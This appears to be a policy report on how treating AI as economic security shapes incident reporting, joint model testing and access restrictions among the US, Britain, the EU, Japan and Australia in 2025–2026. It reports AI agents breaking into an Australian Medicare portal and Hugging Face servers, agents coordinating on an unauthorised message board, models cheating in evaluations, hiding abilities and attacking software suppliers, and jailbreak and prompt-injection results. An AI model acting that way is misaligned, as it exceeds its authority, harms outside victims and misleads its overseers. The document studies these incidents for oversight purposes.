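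The Bennett School and Merchant agree that no middle power can be self-sufficient, and differ mainly over how far to trust the United States. The Bennett School accuses the American government of using weaponized interdependence to punish people who defy it, and cites a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. This is a loose use of the term, which refers to exploiting control of a hub in a network, because any state can refuse a visa. The June order is a much better example.

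### How clubs breed distrust

A government that sorts countries by how much it trusts them can lose the trust of its allies. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kerry (2026) argues that the June order strengthened demand for AI sovereignty. The term usually means that a country controls the AI it relies on, or at least that no foreign government can switch it off. Kerry writes that the order "brands allies as adversaries, moving them to do the same". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technology, called the order "another wake-up call".

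Kerry had seen something similar as acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which implied that it might apply to everyone else. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and Chancellor Angela Merkel called for a European internet. The Obama administration later declassified documents and added safeguards, but the distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

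The June order also distinguished between Americans and foreigners, which undermined the government's aim of selling American AI abroad. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, has promoted the group as a way to "say no to weaponized dependency", according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. He has also argued that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to duplicate one another's investments, according to Brussels Report (2026), but that argument is harder to make to people whose AI model has just stopped working.

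The evidence that the order changed what governments do is weaker than the evidence that it angered them. Kerry reports that about 46 countries are putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, but many of these began before June. Japan had made "strategic autonomy" an aim of its economic security policy years earlier. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration within two weeks of the order, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty". Bitter finds that G7 members likewise want both closer cooperation with the United States and less dependence on it.

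Kerry does not reject trusted partnerships either, and recommends more cooperation with the G7, more safety reviews through the international network of testing bodies, and an American law that makes decisions predictable. So Kerry mainly objects to partnerships whose leader can change the terms suddenly.

Distrust could still damage safety. Governments that build their own models to escape American control increase the number of developers that need oversight, some of which will have little testing experience. These governments may also doubt American test results, particularly if a failed test leads to a ban that benefits American companies. But a country that trains its own models will employ people who understand them and can check foreign developers' claims.

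Countries outside the clubs have a different complaint. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle". China has an obvious interest in describing them that way. In a more measured argument, Zhang, who works at a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, says that the United States starts from security and restricts who may take part, while China starts from development and promotes wide access, and that each approach serves the interests of the country behind it. Zhang warns that the two approaches could harden into rival systems of rules, although most developing countries would rather deal with both sides.

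The United States took part only at working level in a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI, according to Brookings. When organisers asked participants beforehand for their top priority, most groups chose safety, but governments chose capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI. These governments are unlikely to join a safety agreement that offers them only tests and reporting duties, so countries with frontier models may have to offer access in return.

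## What governments and AI companies share about risks

Governments can cooperate only on dangers they know about, and companies usually discover a model's faults before any government does. A company can report a fault to its own government, which can then tell its allies, the public, or even a rival government. Treating AI as an economic security issue may encourage some kinds of sharing and discourage others. For example, an official who fears Chinese hackers has good reason both to collect reports from American companies and to avoid publishing them.

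### From companies to the US government

In October 2023 President Biden made some reporting compulsory through Executive Order 14110. Congress had passed no AI law that gave him this power, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The requirement applied to companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

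Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. These tests covered whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The self-copying tests concern loss of control, so Biden was using a security power to collect information about safety.

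The Commerce Department collected some reports in early 2024 and in September proposed making them quarterly. It had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The White House launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July.

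Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in the software that controls pumps at water utilities. The model's developer can report the flaw to the clearinghouse, where staff check whether it is real, rank it against other flaws and help get a patch to the utilities before an attacker exploits the flaw. The staff also try to stop several companies from scanning the same software at once.

| | Reporting rule under Biden's order | GOLD EAGLE under Trump's order |
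|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Who reports? | Developers of models above a computing threshold, owners of very large clusters | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Who runs it? | Commerce Department | Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director |
| What do they report? | Training plans, protection of weights, test results | Flaws in software |
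| When did it operate? | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since July 2026 |

Biden's rule collected information about AI models. GOLD EAGLE instead collects information about other software that AI models can now break into, so a developer could report many flaws in hospital software without telling the government whether its own model hides mistakes.

Officials can still learn about models through the voluntary review that Trump's order also set up. But the order has them choose models for review based only on "advanced cyber capabilities," and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, calls the review a test of hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from the safety of AI systems to their security against outside attack. It adds that major developers could decline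 to take part, and that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems gives hackers a target.

Companies may hesitate to report even software flaws because they worry about lawsuits. A 2015 law protects those who share cybersecurity information, but it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. At the launch of GOLD EAGLE, a senior official admitted that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in its lawsuit over the administration's AI rules.

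The NSA's role may also discourage companies from taking part, because the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. It sometimes keeps a flaw secret for its own use, as it did with the Windows flaw that criminals exploited in the 2017 WannaCry attack. GOLD EAGLE is meant to fix flaws, but the White House has not published the terms for companies that take part.

Information sharing gives fairly good support to the view that treating AI as an economic security issue crowds out safety measures, at least those not aimed at an adversary. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* finds that White House documents treat AI as both a national security capability and a "strategic economic asset". Under that approach, reports about attackers came back but reports about accidents did not. In his order, Trump also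 boasts of refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In October 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also warned against overregulation and urged officials to work with industry to counter China (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*).

Treating AI as an economic security issue doesn't fully explain the loss of Biden's rule. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the whole executive order that contained it, partly because the party thought the order imposed left-wing ideas. The rule also rested on a defence law, which supports the opposing view that security powers make strict measures possible.

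### From companies to other governments

The EU has made incident reports compulsory without justifying them on security grounds. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious, whether or not an attacker caused it, if a malfunction leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

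Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that adds reporting deadlines, which start when the company learns of the incident. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company's control.

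Usually only officials see these reports. Officials must protect the trade secrets in them, and the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if those regulators have agreed to keep it confidential. The AI Office does not have to publish the reports, so a hospital could go on using a model without knowing that it had failed elsewhere. This secrecy protects companies more than it protects a European lead in AI. It also makes companies more willing to be frank, but outside researchers learn less.

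Japan relies on companies' cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and companies have a duty to help, but there is no penalty for refusing. The incident reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute is to collect will therefore depend on what companies choose to send.

Australia had no reporting duty specific to AI in 2026. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell the government about the most serious cyberattacks within 12 hours, and organisations that lose personal data must warn people who are likely to suffer serious harm. Both duties fall on the victim of an attack, so neither required an AI developer to report what its own model had done, as Australian ministers found out in September 2026.

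The EU requires companies to report under a product safety law, which suggests that governments don't need to treat AI as a security issue to make companies report. Japan talks more about security than Australia does, but neither country can compel a frontier developer to report.

### From governments to allies

In June 2026 someone at OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government revealed that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent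 Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Documents that the government later gave to parliament, together with press reports, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. |
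| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team reads the email in its daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it. |
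| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details. |

OpenAI found the June breach of a Medicare portal only because it was investigating another breach. In July, its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff then searched through billions of earlier test and training runs. OpenAI said it further delayed reporting the Medicare breach because it wanted to finish investigating and send a full account, but admitted that it should have shared its first findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way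 too long'*, 2026).

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to tell anyone in Australia. A duty to notify could have removed most of the four-week delay, but only better monitoring of agents could have shortened the first eight weeks. Australian officials then took twelve days to contact the company, probably in part because OpenAI's email described a weakness in the agency's server and went to an inbox for tips from outsiders. Staff could easily have taken it for a routine report, when OpenAI's own system had broken in.

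No US rule required OpenAI to tell Washington, and none required the US government to pass on a warning. GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse, could have taken a report of the flaw in the Medicare server, but reporting is voluntary, and Protect Democracy complains that outsiders can't tell whether the clearinghouse handles attacks by AI systems. The EU's five-day deadline might not have applied either, because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, while the agent was internal and the victim was in Australia.

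In 1986 Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted that there had been an accident. Within months, governments agreed on a convention that obliges a state to warn others if a nuclear accident on its territory may affect them. Under a similar duty for AI, a company would have to tell its own government before that government could warn others. The company could also warn the victim directly, which would be quicker, but a victim such as a small foreign agency may not know what to do with the warning.

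The case doesn't fit well with the view that the economic security frame limits cooperation to trusted partners. Australia is one of the most trusted US allies, but its alliances did not help because the information belonged to a company rather than the US government. The delay also doesn't show that the frame made anyone withhold information. The reasons OpenAI has given concern its own investigation.

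Allied agencies do share knowledge about ordinary cybersecurity. On 15 July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese bodies issued joint guidance on how to report software vulnerabilities, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. This group of countries fits the trusted-partner view, but the guidance is public, so Chinese companies can use it too. Governments would find it much harder to share a list of unfixed flaws than general guidance on how to report them.

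### From the US government to the public

Officials finished a seven-page framework for the voluntary review of frontier models by the deadline of 1 August 2026, but the White House has kept all of it from the public. The tests and thresholds for deciding which models are dangerously capable of hacking are classified. Officials acknowledged that the framework's rules are not classified, but one told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

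*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had read a draft of the framework. The administration generally left smaller companies and open-source developers out of talks about it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Early knowledge of the rules therefore went to the companies with the most to gain from it.

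Protect Democracy requested the US AI evaluation framework from four agencies in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It argued that the executive branch was choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which companies could release products. The first batch of records ran to 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out.

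The administration agreed in September on what it would search for and then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the national cyber director's office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records:

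- The framework itself, dated 31 July. The office claims that it is exempt as a matter of national security, under the 2015 cybersecurity law and as internal deliberation.
- A draft executive order from May, which the office identified as the record of its legal authority for the programme.
- Emails and one letter that told AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The office says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

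The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. The office now claims this exemption for a document that officials described in August as unclassified, so either someone classified at least part of it later or the two statements conflict. The reason given for withholding the emails suggests that companies help decide who counts as a trusted partner, since those named were first the companies' customers. That makes commercial secrecy and national security hard to separate. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims, and the framework was still secret five months after Trump ordered it.

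A coalition of 28 organisations had asked Trump in September to publish the White House AI framework. Its members range from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, to the consumer group Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may have to withhold some details. But it warns that rules known only to the largest companies could help those companies capture the process, and that Congress can't write good laws without seeing the rules. The coalition also argues that public discussion would help the country "maintain its lead over China". People who want to win the race can therefore also want open rules, if they think openness produces better ones.

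Companies published more than the government did in the same months. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own account the same day. They worked out from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions that some 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy argues that the field learns from such reports, and that the groups now working on a remedy can't know whether the government's tests look for the same fault. OpenAI was less open about the Medicare breach, which its security team had known about for at least two weeks when it published the Hugging Face report.

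This channel best fits the view that treating AI as an economic security issue closes off safety information, because the administration cites national security as its reason for silence. But some of the secrecy dates from the Biden administration, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let government testers see major new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either. The new secrecy matters more because the government can now use what it finds to keep a model off the market.

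### Between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle did not require either side to tell the other anything. The main development in 2025 and 2026 was the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi promised in September 2026.

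The best argument for such a channel is that an accident like the Medicare breach could happen to a Chinese victim. If an American company's agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials would find traces leading back to the United States and might well conclude that the NSA had attacked them. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. The message need not reveal anything about how the model worked, so it carries little of the risk that Bucknall and colleagues see in testing models together.

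The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, even though both expected their arms race to continue. Treating AI as an economic security issue therefore need not stop rivals from warning each other, but American and Chinese leaders have not yet agreed to anything as specific. Their record so far fits both the crowding-out view and the trusted-partner view.

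Washington also can't warn Beijing about an accident it hasn't heard of. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and could expect their own officers to report an accident. American AI companies own their agents, and since January 2025 no federal rule like the one Biden introduced has required them to tell the government what they find.

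## Who tests models together, and for what

A government that tests a model itself does not have to wait for the developer to report a fault. Few governments can do this alone, because testing takes rare skills, a lot of computing power and usually the developer's permission. Governments set up AI safety institutes partly to share this work. Since early 2025, however, the British and American governments have changed their institutes' purpose, and the US government has claimed a role in deciding which foreign testers get access to American models.

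### New names and new duties

In 2024 Britain's institute (UK AISI) said its mission was to "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". It took its present name on 14 February 2025. When ministers announced the new name, they said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a team on criminal misuse. In December 2025 its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described its tests as covering "domains critical to national security and public safety".

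UK AISI still appears to study models that malfunction on their own, which the Center for AI Policy feared the new mission left out. Since the change, the institute has listed tests of whether models can copy themselves, whether they hide their abilities from testers and whether they would sabotage safety research. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also still studies flattery and political misinformation, which have little to do with national security.

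The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of duties:

| | US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help American companies innovate while keeping commercial AI secure |
| Risks | Harm to national security, public safety and individual rights | Demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
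| Models | Mainly American models, by agreement with their developers | American models on the same terms, and adversaries' models, including hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence |
| Competition | No comparable duty | Assess how far other countries use foreign AI and the state of international competition |
| Other governments | Develop shared approaches with other institutes | Represent US interests and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology |

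The two bodies overlap a good deal. Both test whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, and both depend on voluntary agreements with companies. But a country's market position is not a safety risk, so the duty to assess competition fits an economic security agency better than a safety institute. The duty to resist foreign regulation also makes cooperation awkward, because the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the AI Act against American developers, belongs to the same international network of testing bodies as CAISI.

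The network, which first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also has a new name. In San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became its coordinator. The British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but dropping "safety" may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. CAISI hosted the meeting, and two months later it wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026). Japan, Australia, Singapore and Canada have all kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes.

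### What governments have tested together

The British and American institutes started with a broad agreement. In April 2024 they promised to test advanced models jointly, share research and staff, and share access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. These are the main joint tests that governments have published since then:

| Published | Testers | Model | Subject |
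|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | UK and US | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | UK and US | OpenAI's o1, before release | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development |
| June 2025 | International network | Models already on the market | How models behave in different languages |
| July 2025 | International network | AI agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks |
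| July 2026 | UK and US | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, after release | Cyberattacks |

In 2024, the British and American institutes tested American models for several dangers while the developers could still change them. Their 2026 test of a Chinese model covered one danger and took place after the developer had released it.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July, so defenders had a few days to prepare before anyone could download the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main experiments.

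The first used ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

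In the second experiment, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. They also warned that the test network had no defenders and that setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model.

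The results are useful to any country whose companies might be attacked by someone using Kimi K3. They don't cover biological weapons, for example, or whether the model deceives its users. The testers said they chose a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, so policy was not the only reason for the narrow scope.

The network has moved from testing models to agreeing on how to test them. Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes this as a move from exchanging information to sharing concrete best practices. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, such as that a test needs a clear purpose. They hadn't settled how to evaluate a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone. That July they met in Seoul and published guidance on automated tests. UK AISI's list of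 its own work includes no joint exercise by the network after July 2025.

Shared methods are valuable because test results depend on how the tests are run. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and it has also found that a model's score can rise when testers let it use more computing power. Two governments that handle these problems differently could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. Rasser's proposal that allies accept each other's results therefore depends on their agreeing how to handle them. But guidance on methods doesn't commit anyone to giving foreign testers access to a model.

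### Testing the competition

CAISI has done much of its most visible work on Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

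These are ordinary safety measurements that a hospital choosing a model should want to know. But CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives. The price comparison has no bearing on safety, though it does help American companies sell. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to argue that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

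CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's, and wrote of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector". These results mainly show how far China is behind.

The joint report on Kimi K3 is similar in some ways. It includes a chart of how the best American and Chinese models have improved at hacking over time, so a British safety body has now helped to measure the American lead.

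A gap like this also matters for safety. In separate research, UK AISI found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can read the gap as the time defenders have to fix their software before anyone can download a model with the same abilities as the closed ones.

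The same test can serve safety or economic security, depending on what officials measure and how they use the results. A safety institute would test the most dangerous models regardless of who made them, while an economic security agency would publish the faults of foreign models and use American ones as the standard for comparison. CAISI also tests American models, but it doesn't have to publish the results.

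### Permission to use and permission to test

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and itself chose who could use the model. UK AISI had tested it first and reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told Parliament that the institute was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before release.

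Japan got access by another route, with the news passing between finance ministers as it might for a loan or a tariff exemption. On 12 May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Katayama announced on 22 May that this would happen within two weeks (The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026)). In early June Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that these included the Japanese government and several financial institutions. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed "the expanded access for like-minded nations".

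Japan received permission to use the model, but that is not enough to evaluate it. Evaluators may need a version with its safeguards switched off, enough computing power for many long attempts, and complete records of what the model did. They also need access early enough for the developer to act on what they find. Japanese officials described plans to fix software and said little about testing the model. Britain's institute tested it, so Britain could publish a judgement of how dangerous it was.

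In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, Tanabe (2026), a researcher at a Japanese economic institute, expected such arrangements to split AI into two tiers, one for everybody and one for approved users. Tanabe advised governments to secure access through diplomacy and to consider building their own models. The Japanese version appeared in late May, before the June order against Anthropic. Japan's diplomatic success did not protect the country from that order.

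Observers disagree about what caused the order. Rasser traces it to a competitor's report about the model's safeguards. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, others say that Anthropic had given a powerful version to a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If so, the dispute was more about who may grant access than about what the model could do.

The restrictions also affected foreign safety institutes, as *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, pointed out. Chatham House argued that this did not make the United States readier for a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and that it weakened the evidence and trust governments would need in one. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI,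 according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

In September, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model for testing there (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

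A senior American official gave two reasons. The first was that US systems should be secure before partners got the models. This makes some sense, because a model that finds flaws in American software is more dangerous while the flaws remain. But giving a few British government testers access adds little to that danger, and a hostile state would find them a harder target than most of the companies already using such models. The second reason, "Because they're American companies", concerns ownership rather than risk.

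The official did not mention a third possible reason. During a routine test earlier in 2026, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later studied why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an attack through a software supplier, and it has since tightened the security of its tests. A government could reasonably ask a foreign tester to fix such a problem before handing over a stronger model.

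A rule that American testers review a model first can leave British testers too little time to test it, or prevent them from testing it at all. If the Americans finish five days before the planned release, for example, the British don't have time to run long simulations, check the results and let the company fix any problems they find.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

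It is less clear whether other governments have the same freedom, because the White House has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. The reversal shows that the administration does not currently object to British testing, but it doesn't show whether companies need permission to let Japan or Australia test their models, or whether officials could renew the request without telling anyone. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the system de facto licensing that is "voluntary" only in name.

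Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of such a power among ten gaps in Britain's rules. The committee also noted that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, build most of the leading models. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but if Washington told an American company not to share its model, the company would probably obey and delay its British launch.

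### New testers in Japan and Australia

Japan's AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. It counted about 200 at UK AISI and about 60 each at CAISI and the EU's AI Office, though Rasser's figure for CAISI is half that. The Japanese cabinet's first AI plan, in December 2025, called for the institute to roughly double in size immediately, to about 60 people. In the second plan, the government wants the new recruits to have technical expertise.

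The Japan AI Safety Institute's tasks are growing faster than its staff. Under the second plan, it is supposed to assess how good frontier models are at hacking and develop the ability to test guardrails, in addition to the national security tests. Ministries are then meant to use the results in their own rules. In March the institute wrote that it would start building facilities for such evaluations, and that Japan still needed to explore the kind of cooperation with companies that the British and American institutes have. It had signed a memorandum with Anthropic the previous October. It also complained that AI specialists are scarce, that civil service pay limits what it can offer them, and that the many bodies it works with have different rules on handling information.

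The institute's definition of AI safety is much wider than the tasks in the plan, and includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. The institute has so few people that the national security tests could easily leave little time for the rest, though the plan doesn't require it to stop its other work.

Australia's institute has a budget of A$29.4 million over four years. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compares this with about A$11 million a year in Singapore and A$50 million over five years in Canada. So Australia spends less each year than Singapore, which has less than a quarter of Australia's population.

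The Australian institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate and with CSIRO, the national science agency. Its research with CSIRO is on how to make AI systems act on their users' goals, and with the Gradient Institute it studies what happens when AI agents interact. It also has agreements with AI companies, including one with Anthropic for joint safety evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. Its head, Kate Conroy, wants to cover harms that Australians, especially the most vulnerable, already suffer, as well as frontier risks. Following Merchant's advice to concentrate on national security would therefore mean giving up much of the plan.

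Australia's AI Safety Institute counts the network's joint exercises among its main work. Those exercises have given smaller institutes practice with tests they could not easily run alone. If the network now writes guidance instead of running joint exercises, Australia loses more than Britain.

### Narrower, but not smaller

No government appears to have left the network, and countries outside the United States have been making new agreements with each other. Britain and Australia signed one in May 2026. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of "trusted partners such as Australia" when announcing it, according to the UK government. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security on 30 June, less than three weeks after the American order.

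These agreements offer less than the one Britain and the United States made in 2024. The Australian government lists the aims of its agreement with Britain as sharing information, doing joint research and supporting the network. Access to models isn't among them, and neither country could promise much of it, since American companies own the models that matter most.

Joint testing of frontier models before release has narrowed. The two published examples date from 2024, when the American institute still had its old name and duties. Governments may have tested other models together since then without disclosing it, especially if the tests used classified information, so the public record could overstate the decline. UK AISI has also continued to test models directly with their developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

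This record only partly supports the view that economic security limits cooperation to trusted partners. The White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain for more than two weeks, even though Britain had the closest testing agreement with the United States and the most experienced testers. American officials seem to rank even their closest partner behind the American government, and to decide case by case how long it has to wait. Britain has regained access, but no treaty or published rule would prevent another such request.

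## Restrictions that governments place on their own AI companies

Testers can find that a model is dangerous, but others decide what happens to it. In June 2026 the US government caused one American company to withdraw two models and another to postpone a launch, without any law on AI safety. The EU has such a law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use it to take a model off the market. Japanese and Australian officials can do little more than ask companies to act.

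The American steps followed one another quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The Defense Department labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk". |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on the voluntary review of frontier models. |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national's access to the two models. Anthropic switches both off. |
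| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies only. |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls. |
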